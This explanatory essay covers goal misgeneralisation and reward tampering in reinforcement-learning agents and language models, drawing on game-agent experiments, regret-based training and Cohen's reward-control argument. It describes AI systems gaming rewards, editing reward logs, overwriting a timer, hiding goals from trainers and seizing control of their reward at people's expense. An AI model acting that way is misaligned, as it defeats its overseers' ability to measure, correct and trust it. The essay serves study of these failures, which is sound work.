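# How AI models can learn to maximise a reward signal or a proxy instead of the intended goal

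## What it means for a model to learn the wrong objective

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it for game-playing agents and robots, and in the later stages of training the language models behind chatbots. They intend the score to stand for something they want, such as a correct answer or a finished task. But a model can score well throughout training and still learn to pursue either the score itself or some feature of the training situations that happened to accompany success. This may not show until someone uses the model in conditions unlike those of training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call one well-studied form of this failure "goal misgeneralisation".

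### How reward changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns to keep a room near 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the policy comes to favour heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one.

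The grader is whatever assigns the reward. For the thermostat, it can be a line of code. For a language model, it may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In the language model's case, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is usually a single number for that response.

The learning happens in the update. In its simplest form, for one action *a* that the policy took in state *s*, the update is

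θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and α is a small positive step size. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the average for that state. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to shift the parameters to make the action more probable. The update therefore makes the action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

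Reward enters this formula only through A, which multiplies a change to the parameters. The thermostat need never receive the reward as an input, and no step of the procedure writes "keep the room at 70°F" or "get reward" into the policy. Turner (2022) argued from this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations were active in the robot's network at the time, probably those for recognising and grabbing rubbish. A desire to have the button pressed would have to develop in addition. Turner thought reward was unlikely to become a trained agent's main aim, but that it could, most directly if the agent was already acting to get reward when the reward arrived.

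Turner argues that although training picks out policies that earn a lot of reward, it need not favour policies that seek reward over those with other goals. In Turner's example, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, which is the only red thing around. Training that favours getting reward then favours reaching the object, and reaching red things, just as strongly.

### Two objectives with the same training record

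Suppose a company trains a model to sort its mail. The model should forward invoices to the accounts department and leave everything else in the inbox. A clerk who never makes a mistake grades 1,000 training emails and gives one point for each correct decision. 200 of the emails are invoices, and all 200 happen to have a PDF attached. The other 800 have no attachments. A policy that forwards invoices earns 1,000 points, and so does a policy that forwards any email with a PDF, whatever the email says.

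| Email | "Forward invoices" | "Forward PDFs" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: invoice with a PDF | forward | forward |
| Training: other mail, no attachment | leave | leave |
| Later: invoice typed into the message | forward | leave |
| Later: job applicant's CV as a PDF | leave | forward |

The two policies get the same scores from the clerk because they make the same decision on every email the clerk sees. Another million emails of the same two kinds would not change this, but a few typed invoices would, because the PDF policy would lose points on them. At least one other policy also fits the record perfectly, which is to do whatever adds to the clerk's tally. It matches "forward invoices" as long as the clerk is right and the model cannot alter the tally itself.

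The *intended objective* is what the designers want the model to pursue during and after training, which in this example is getting invoices to accounts. The *learned objective* is the one that best describes what the trained model pursues, including in situations that training did not cover. Having a PDF is a *proxy*, something that goes along with the intended objective in training but may not do so elsewhere, usually in deployment, when the model is used after training.

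Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two objectives have exactly the same set of best policies in every training condition. Their example is closer to how developers use language models. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is presumably where the developers most wanted help.

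Such policies earn the same reward in training, so which one the model learns depends on other factors. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point to the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The result also depends on chance, for instance on the random initial values of the parameters.

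### The definition of goal misgeneralisation

In words, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues an objective other than the intended one, though that objective scored well in training. Friedl and colleagues give a formal version, which loses little if one relaxes "optimal" to "nearly optimal". Let U be the objective that the developers both want and reward, and let π be the trained policy. Then π misgeneralises its goal if there is some other objective U′ such that

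1. in the training situations, π comes close to the best attainable score on U;
2. in the new situations, π comes close to the best attainable score on U′;
3. in those same new situations, π falls far short of the best attainable score on U.

If the mail model received 100 typed invoices and 100 CVs in deployment, the PDF policy would make the correct decision on all 200 under U′ and on none under U.

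Friedl and colleagues also prove a general result about training situations that are ambiguous between U and some U′ that diverges badly from it elsewhere. A training method that can return any policy that is optimal in those situations can return one that later pursues U′. The result covers methods that don't favour any of the equally good policies over the others, whereas real learning methods do favour some. It also gives no probability that a given method will land on U′. But it shows that perfect training scores don't guarantee anything about the objective behind them without some further fact about the method.

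Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. A mail model that cannot read and only detects attachments meets the three conditions above for goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues would attribute its failure to a missing capability.

### Incompetence, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

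Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied an agent that failed in two different ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot demonstrated the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. One failure was incompetence: when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, its skills did not carry over, and it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent.

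Then they restored the view and swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around the obstacles and followed the new partner from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. Its skills had carried over, but it used them to follow the partner. It also scored far worse than the stuck agent. Standing still or wandering at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, while the follower's score was far below zero.

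Nobody rewarded this agent for a wrong sphere, whereas in *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, the reward itself is wrong and the model earns a high score by exploiting the flaw. If the clerk, short of time, counted any email with "invoice" in its subject line as an invoice, the model could learn to add the word to newsletters before forwarding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a real example, which it classes as goal misspecification: feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

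One can distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by checking whether the designers would endorse every score in the training record. If they would, the reward was right on the training cases and the fault lies in what the model learned from them. Ruling out incompetence requires an experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two checks on game-playing agents. The researchers scored each agent on levels where the same behaviour achieves both the proxy and the true goal, to confirm that it could still play. They also scored it by the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. An agent that does badly by the true goal and well by the proxy has kept its abilities but is using them to pursue a different goal.

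The distinction between reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation is less clear than their definitions imply. Suppose the engineer who labels code makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that a model can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal for the reward will then repeat those mistakes. This counts as reward hacking because the reward was wrong. If the engineer makes mistakes only on code that comes up after training, training may still produce the same policy, "say what the engineer would say", but the failure now counts as goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have proposed finer classifications, partly to deal with such cases.

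### What "goal" means here

Condition 2 of the definition is too easy to meet, because for any behaviour, someone can invent an objective that it maximises. The upside-down agent, for example, could be described as pursuing the objective of staying stuck. Shah and colleagues rule out such cases informally, by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the matter into a statistical test. Theirs were the first experimental demonstrations of the failure, among them a game agent that ran past the coin that had earned it every reward in training. Their test compares two explanations of a recorded run of behaviour, τ. Either τ came from an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, or it came from a "device" d, a fixed rule with no aim. Each explanation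 gets an average over its candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over devices d

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new situation and its runs are more probable, on average, under the explanation that it is an agent pursuing a goal than under the explanation that it is not. The same probabilities can then be used to find which reward function R best fits a run τ, since P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R). Whether a policy meets this definition depends on the prior probabilities chosen, and Langosco and colleagues did the calculation explicitly only for a small game on a grid of squares.

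A goal in this sense is a description of behaviour and does not imply consciousness. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means ascribing beliefs and aims to a system when doing so is useful. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends the stance for AI because it permits precise statements about behaviour while leaving open whether the system has mental states. Shah and colleagues likewise do not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, count even a model's tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one as a motivation.

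Some researchers think that the field attributes goals to AI models too freely. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Observers at the time thought they saw sentences, but the chimpanzee Nim may simply have learned that signing rapidly for food brought it sooner. Language models are also harder to interpret because one model will play many characters on request, so a goal it displays in one fictional scenario may not predict its behaviour outside that scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. With a dog, an observer can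 assume that it wants food and infer what it believes from its actions.

These are good objections to a goal inferred from a single scenario, but they have less force against a description that yields predictions. Anyone who says the mail model forwards PDFs is predicting what it will do with the CV and the typed invoice, and that prediction can be wrong. The "device" in Langosco and colleagues' test is also the kind of dull rival hypothesis that Summerfield and colleagues want to see. Still, it is easier to identify the goal of a game agent with a handful of plausible objectives than that of a language model that may change roles between prompts, so a claim about a language model's goal should state the range of prompts over which it holds.

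A model's behaviour is even harder to predict when the model understands what its developers would penalise. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares a model that does what its designers intend with a deceptive model that pursues a different goal and knows it would be penalised for showing it. The two behave identically in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore treats good behaviour as weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. A behavioural test can distinguish the two models only in a situation where the deceptive one expects no penalty.

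## Game agents and small models that learned the wrong goal

Alignment researchers were discussing goal misgeneralisation under other names by 2016, but nobody had yet demonstrated it in a trained agent. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed testing for it with a navigation task in which a location would serve as the proxy, and Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which keys are scarce during training and plentiful afterwards. Langosco and colleagues built both, added two games of their own, and published the results in 2022.

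The researchers adapted most of their games from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates each level afresh. The agents were neural networks that saw only the pixels on the screen. By default, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Procgen varies its levels to stop agents from memorising a route, and this worked, since the agents played well on levels they had never seen. But the researchers kept one feature the same in every training level, so the agents got no information about whether that feature mattered.

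### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, worth 10, and ends the episode. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Four years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still used this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

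Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in all the training levels. The researchers trained more agents, moving the coin in a growing share of the levels to see how many exceptions it takes to tell the two goals apart. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more reduced it further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin and used this as a baseline. The agent that had only seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than expected from the baseline, so the coin may have attracted it somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests it was collecting coins by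 accident.

Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin moved. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere, including far to the left, where they had never seen one. So the training levels only needed to include enough cases in which running to the end was not quite the same as reaching the coin, and did not need to resemble the test levels closely.

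### Corners, colours and keys

The other three Procgen games take place in mazes, with a new layout for each level.

| Game | Same throughout training | Changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze II | The target is a yellow diagonal line | The maze holds a red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
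| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In Maze I, a little variety in training helped less than it had in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because "go to the corner" no longer matched the reward perfectly in training, and it suggests that agents can keep following an imperfect proxy if it is right often enough.

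Maze II places both objects at random, so location can't explain the agent's choice. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. Whether this was a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since training on a yellow line rewards "find lines" and "find yellow things" equally. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

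In the game keys and chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key, which has no other use. While keys were scarce, almost any key was worth fetching, so an agent that simply hunted for keys did well. The agent learned to pursue keys for their own sake. In the test, half the keys were useless, but it went out of its way to collect them all. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed keys.

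The keys-and-chests agent still opens chests, so it is unclear how badly an agent must do before its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. One could compare the agent's score with what it earned in training, or with what a good player could earn on the same level. The second comparison is fairer because even a good player may earn little on some levels.

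### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts from the current screen how much reward is still to come. The two share most of their network. Training uses the critic's prediction to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. Both parts learn from the same rewards, so one might expect them to learn the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall.

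The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An actor that sought whatever the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, even though the critic's prediction had peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value something closer to being at the wall. Inspecting the critic would therefore have given the wrong idea of what the agent was pursuing. Even if the critic had correctly valued the coin, the actor might still have run past it.

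### A bad guide and a needless question

Another team, studying how agents learn from watching others, built the agent that followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the route. It got no reward specifically for following, though training included a side task of predicting where the partner was.

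Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent would follow a bad partner to the first wrong sphere, register the penalty and start exploring on its own. This agent's partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never had to learn to stop following when it was penalised.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the two values before giving the answer. They tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

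Gopher adapted well to problems with one or three unknown variables. When there were none, it still asked a question, even though the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after the person replied "6" it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This seems the weakest of their examples as evidence of a goal, because all ten dialogues in the prompt had a question before the answer, and a model could be copying that format. But copying alone would not explain why Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three.

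In two other experiments by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own success produced the new situation. One was a grid world where apples give a reward, collisions with monsters give a penalty, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable, and then let it play for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters partway through but went on collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

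In the other experiment, the agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not return after the last one had gone, the agent wiped them out and never recovered. Continued training can therefore correct a wrong goal, but only if the agent has not already done something irreversible.

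### Which failures arose by themselves

Only the sphere agent's failure clearly arose without anyone trying to produce it. Shah and colleagues give one other possible case, InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the failure would be reward hacking. A member of the InstructGPT team guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent.

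The researchers designed the other examples to make the systems fail. One of them later recalled that the monster game needed a lot of adjustment. In early versions the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The Gopher experiment worked immediately, but another idea did not work. The team thought a model used to summarising news might invent facts when it summarised essays that contained few. It sometimes did, but they could not see a consistent goal in its odd behaviour.

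These examples show that the failure can happen, but they are very little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause problems when varied.

### Are these goals, or habits and incompetence?

A sceptic could attribute these agents' behaviour to incompetence or habit. Ordinary incompetence is easy to rule out in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin.

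An agent that never needed to look for the coin or the cheese may not have learned to recognise it, a subtler kind of incompetence that is harder to rule out. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this by looking inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region of squares at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. They could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the path.

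Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a place they chose by changing a single value out of 32,768, although this worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the top right.

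This agent could detect the cheese and go to it. It had learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and the layout of the maze influenced which it chose. It is therefore too simple to say that the agent learned the corner instead of the cheese, at least for an agent whose training included some variety.

CoinRun's agent can't have memorised a sequence of moves, because it gets through levels it has never seen. But the experiment with the permeable wall does little to settle whether the agent is acting from habit. It was a good test of whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, and the result favoured "go right". Yet an agent that walks through the wall to where there is nothing to gain looks, if anything, more like it is acting from habit than one that stops at the wall.

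The formal test of goal-directedness does better at telling the two apart, though Langosco and colleagues ran it on scripted movements in a 20-by-20 grid rather than on their game agents. One script always took the shortest path from any starting point to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability above 99.9% that it was an agent pursuing a goal. Another script wandered at random until it came across a memorised route and then followed it, and its probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

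Brown and Young offer evidence from trained agents. They trained 108 of them to reach one target object, or one target and then another, and afterwards put each agent in mazes with two objects, trying all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents. If an agent had only a bundle of separate habits, its choices among these pairs could easily have been inconsistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as

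P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of cases. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, including in situations that training had never touched.

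After the second stage of training, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the second target lacked them. This suggests that training on the right goal later may not fully remove a wrong one. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the result may be less clear with other setups.

### Training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short

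More varied training fixed several of these failures, and the sphere agent's team likewise proposed training with a wider range of partners. But designers have to know what to vary, and nobody can list everything that stayed the same in training. A situation that would reveal the wrong goal may also appear in training too rarely to have much effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, published in 2025, addresses this second problem.

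Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but ten of 1,000 training mazes, and the best possible score in each maze is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner may score 0 in those ten mazes, but its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average but in practice always falls short, and if it can stop 0.01 short, it can stop at this agent. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. When the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy is no greater than the margin by which training may miss the best average, some policy will satisfy the training objective and then pursue the proxy in deployment. Like Friedl and colleagues' result, the theorem does not show how likely training is to find such a policy.

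The proposed alternative works with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the agent gets. For a policy π on a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = best achievable score on θ − score of π on θ

The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret can be as high as 1 on a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across all levels. While the agent learns, a second procedure, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes it train on those. An agent that ignores the cheese will therefore get more and more mazes in which ignoring it leads to high regret.

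According to the second theorem, if training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score in deployment will be within ε of the best achievable, whatever the mix of levels there. This is because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore also on average across any mix of levels.

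Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every agent scores 0 on them. An adversary looking for low scores would fill the training with these mazes, but their regret is zero because no agent could do better. When the researchers tried training agents on the levels with the lowest scores, the agents failed to become competent at any levels.

They tested the regret method in three grid worlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and keys-and-chests games unless about 10% of the training levels were revealing ones. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner game, every version of the regret method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with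 less. The strongest version was given the exact regret and used an adversary that also made altered copies of difficult levels. It worked well in all three games at every share above zero they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

The researchers could compute exact regret because a program can find the best route through a small maze. For most tasks the best possible score is unknown, so they also tried estimating regret from the best score the agent had ever reached on the level. With this estimate, the strongest adversary did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Chests are rare on the revealing levels, so the agent seldom reached a high score there by luck, and its estimated regret was small even though its true regret was large.

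The adversary is also limited to situations it can generate. When no training level was revealing, the method worked only if the adversary could alter levels by moving the cheese out of the corner or changing the numbers of keys and chests. Designers do not need to know which situations are revealing, but they must supply a simulator that can produce them. Some fairly successful agents still missed the cheese in certain positions. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot tell which level it is in, because there may then be no single policy that is good on all levels.

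The method also depends on the reward being correct on the rare levels it selects, which designers are least likely to have checked. It calculates regret from the recorded reward, so it cannot expose an agent whose goal is to maximise that record, because if the agent succeeded, its regret would be zero on every level.

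## An agent that maximises the stored reward number

The thermostat that learns to keep a room near 70°F gets its reward from the room indirectly. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a line of code (the grader) turns the reading into a 1 or a 0. The training program stores that number in a variable, uses it to update the policy, and may copy it to a log file for the developers to follow progress. The thermostat can only switch a heater on and off, but a more capable agent that ran the whole building, including its computers, could interfere at any of these stages. Each stage therefore gives such an agent a possible objective.

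| Stage | Possible learned objective | What the agent could do when the room is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Keep the room near 70°F | Turn on the heater |
| Thermometer | Keep the reading near 70°F | Put a lamp next to the thermometer |
| Grader | Make the grader return a 1 | Change the target temperature in its code |
| Variable used in the update | Make the variable hold a 1 | Write a 1 into the computer's memory |
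| Log file | Make the log show a 1 | Edit the file |

If the agent controls only the heater, all five objectives lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. Once it can do more, the results depend on where it interferes, because a change at one stage affects only that stage and the later ones. The lamp produces a good reading, a reward of 1 and a 1 in the log, but the room stays cold. Editing the log doesn't change the room, the reading or the reward.

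Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or records reward instead of doing the rewarded task. Wireheading is a looser term for acting on one's own reward signal, named after the idea of stimulating a brain's pleasure centres through a wire. It is not always clear where the reward process begins. In one case, an AI that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer to return zero. In the discussion of Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), one reader thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself, while another replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera. On the second view, overwriting the timer is closer to giving the reward function false data than to changing the function.

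### Editing the log

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, uses a log file to show that whether a motivation succeeds in training can depend on what the agent can reach. The paper gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent can do a task well enough to earn a reward of 0.8. It can also skip the task, get 0 from the grader, and change the stored reward numbers. The baseline is the average reward in this situation, 0.5, and the advantage is the reward used in the update minus the baseline.

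| Action | Reward used in the update | Reward in the log | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Edit only the log | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Change the variable that the update uses | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

A log-seeker is an agent that aims for the highest possible number in the log. If it cannot change the log or the variable, it does best by doing the task, which puts 0.8 in the log. The update also receives 0.8, so training strengthens both the log-seeking and doing the task. If the agent can edit the log, it chooses to write a 1 there instead. The update then receives 0 and makes this choice less probable. If the agent can change the variable to 1 before the program copies it to the log, both the log and the update receive 1, and training strengthens the tampering more than it strengthened doing the task.

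Mallen and Shlegeris generalise from such cases, arguing that an agent motivated by something other than reward can still do well in training if that thing shares a cause with reward and the agent pursues it by acting on that cause. Here the shared cause is the finished task, so a log-seeker with no access to the log has to finish the task. In training it looks exactly like an agent that cares about the task.

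The two agents may not behave differently until deployment. Suppose the developers keep the log out of reach throughout training, then have the agent maintain their servers, where it can edit the log file. The log-seeker can now write a 1 without doing anything useful. No update will discourage this if training has ended, and even if training continues, the update will come only after the first edit.

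Occasional access during training might not help much either. If the agent could edit the log in one training episode in 1,000, a log-seeker would earn 0.7992 on average and an agent that always did the task would earn 0.8. Training can easily fail to correct for a difference that small, for the same reason that ordinary training fails to correct for a few mazes with the cheese out of its corner. The penalty might also teach the agent to stop seeking high numbers in the log, or only to stop editing the log in situations like that one.

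Locking the log prevents tampering, but it also removes the situations in which a log-seeker behaves differently from the intended agent, so developers have less evidence of which one they have trained. They could recover some of that evidence by giving the agent access to a decoy log in tests, provided it could not tell that the log was a decoy.

Mallen and Shlegeris also describe an agent whose objective is not in the table. Their "wireheader" seeks certain patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to success, much as emotions such as happiness are tied to success in humans. It would usually act like an agent that seeks reward, but it would agree to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

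### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

The log-seeker pursues the number in the log even if the log has no effect on anything else. A more flexible agent might be unsure what its reward depends on and try to find out. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would probably seize control of its reward, with disastrous results for people.

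Cohen and Hutter explain the idea to general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. They assume the number is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring what people want. The developers point a camera at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

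The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can test these by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent gets a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. After that, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera, regardless of what happens to the world.

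Whether the agent should bother with the test depends roughly on this comparison:

p × g × T > c

Here p is the probability that the agent assigns to the camera hypothesis, and g is the extra reward per step it could get if that hypothesis is true. T is the number of future steps it cares about, and c is the reward it gives up to run the test. In the example, g is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose p is 0.01 and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, so c is 0.6. The agent should run the test if it cares about the next 10,000 steps, because the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, far more than 0.6. If it cares about only the next five steps, the expected gain falls to 0.02 and it should not run the test.

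Cohen goes through the full argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
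4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent's possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to control its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the agent using the sheet of paper, and the last two are needed to conclude that the result is a catastrophe. The agent can always do more to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. As Cohen puts it, if the agent can raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so. Protection takes energy that people need for growing food and other purposes, and the agent would win the resulting contest.

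### How well the premises hold

The premise about hypotheses is false of many existing agents. The agent that followed a bad partner from one wrong sphere to the next kept following it, even though it could observe its penalties. Cohen accepts that an agent can do narrow tasks well without working out where its reward comes from, but thinks that some difficult and valuable work will require it to do so. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, can only do well if it uses its first few attempts at each game to discover what earns points. Cohen suspects that goal misgeneralisation limits how capable an agent can become, because an agent prone to it settles on one explanation of its past success when it should be testing several.

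Rational planning is a safer assumption, though not a certain one. Cohen has designed an agent for which the assumption fails, but thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning would not produce such an agent by accident. The interview also describes a pessimistic agent, which considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. At least one model is likely to predict a low reward for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, so the agent would have a reason not to cover the camera even if it suspected that this would work. It would presumably also avoid many new things its developers want it to try.

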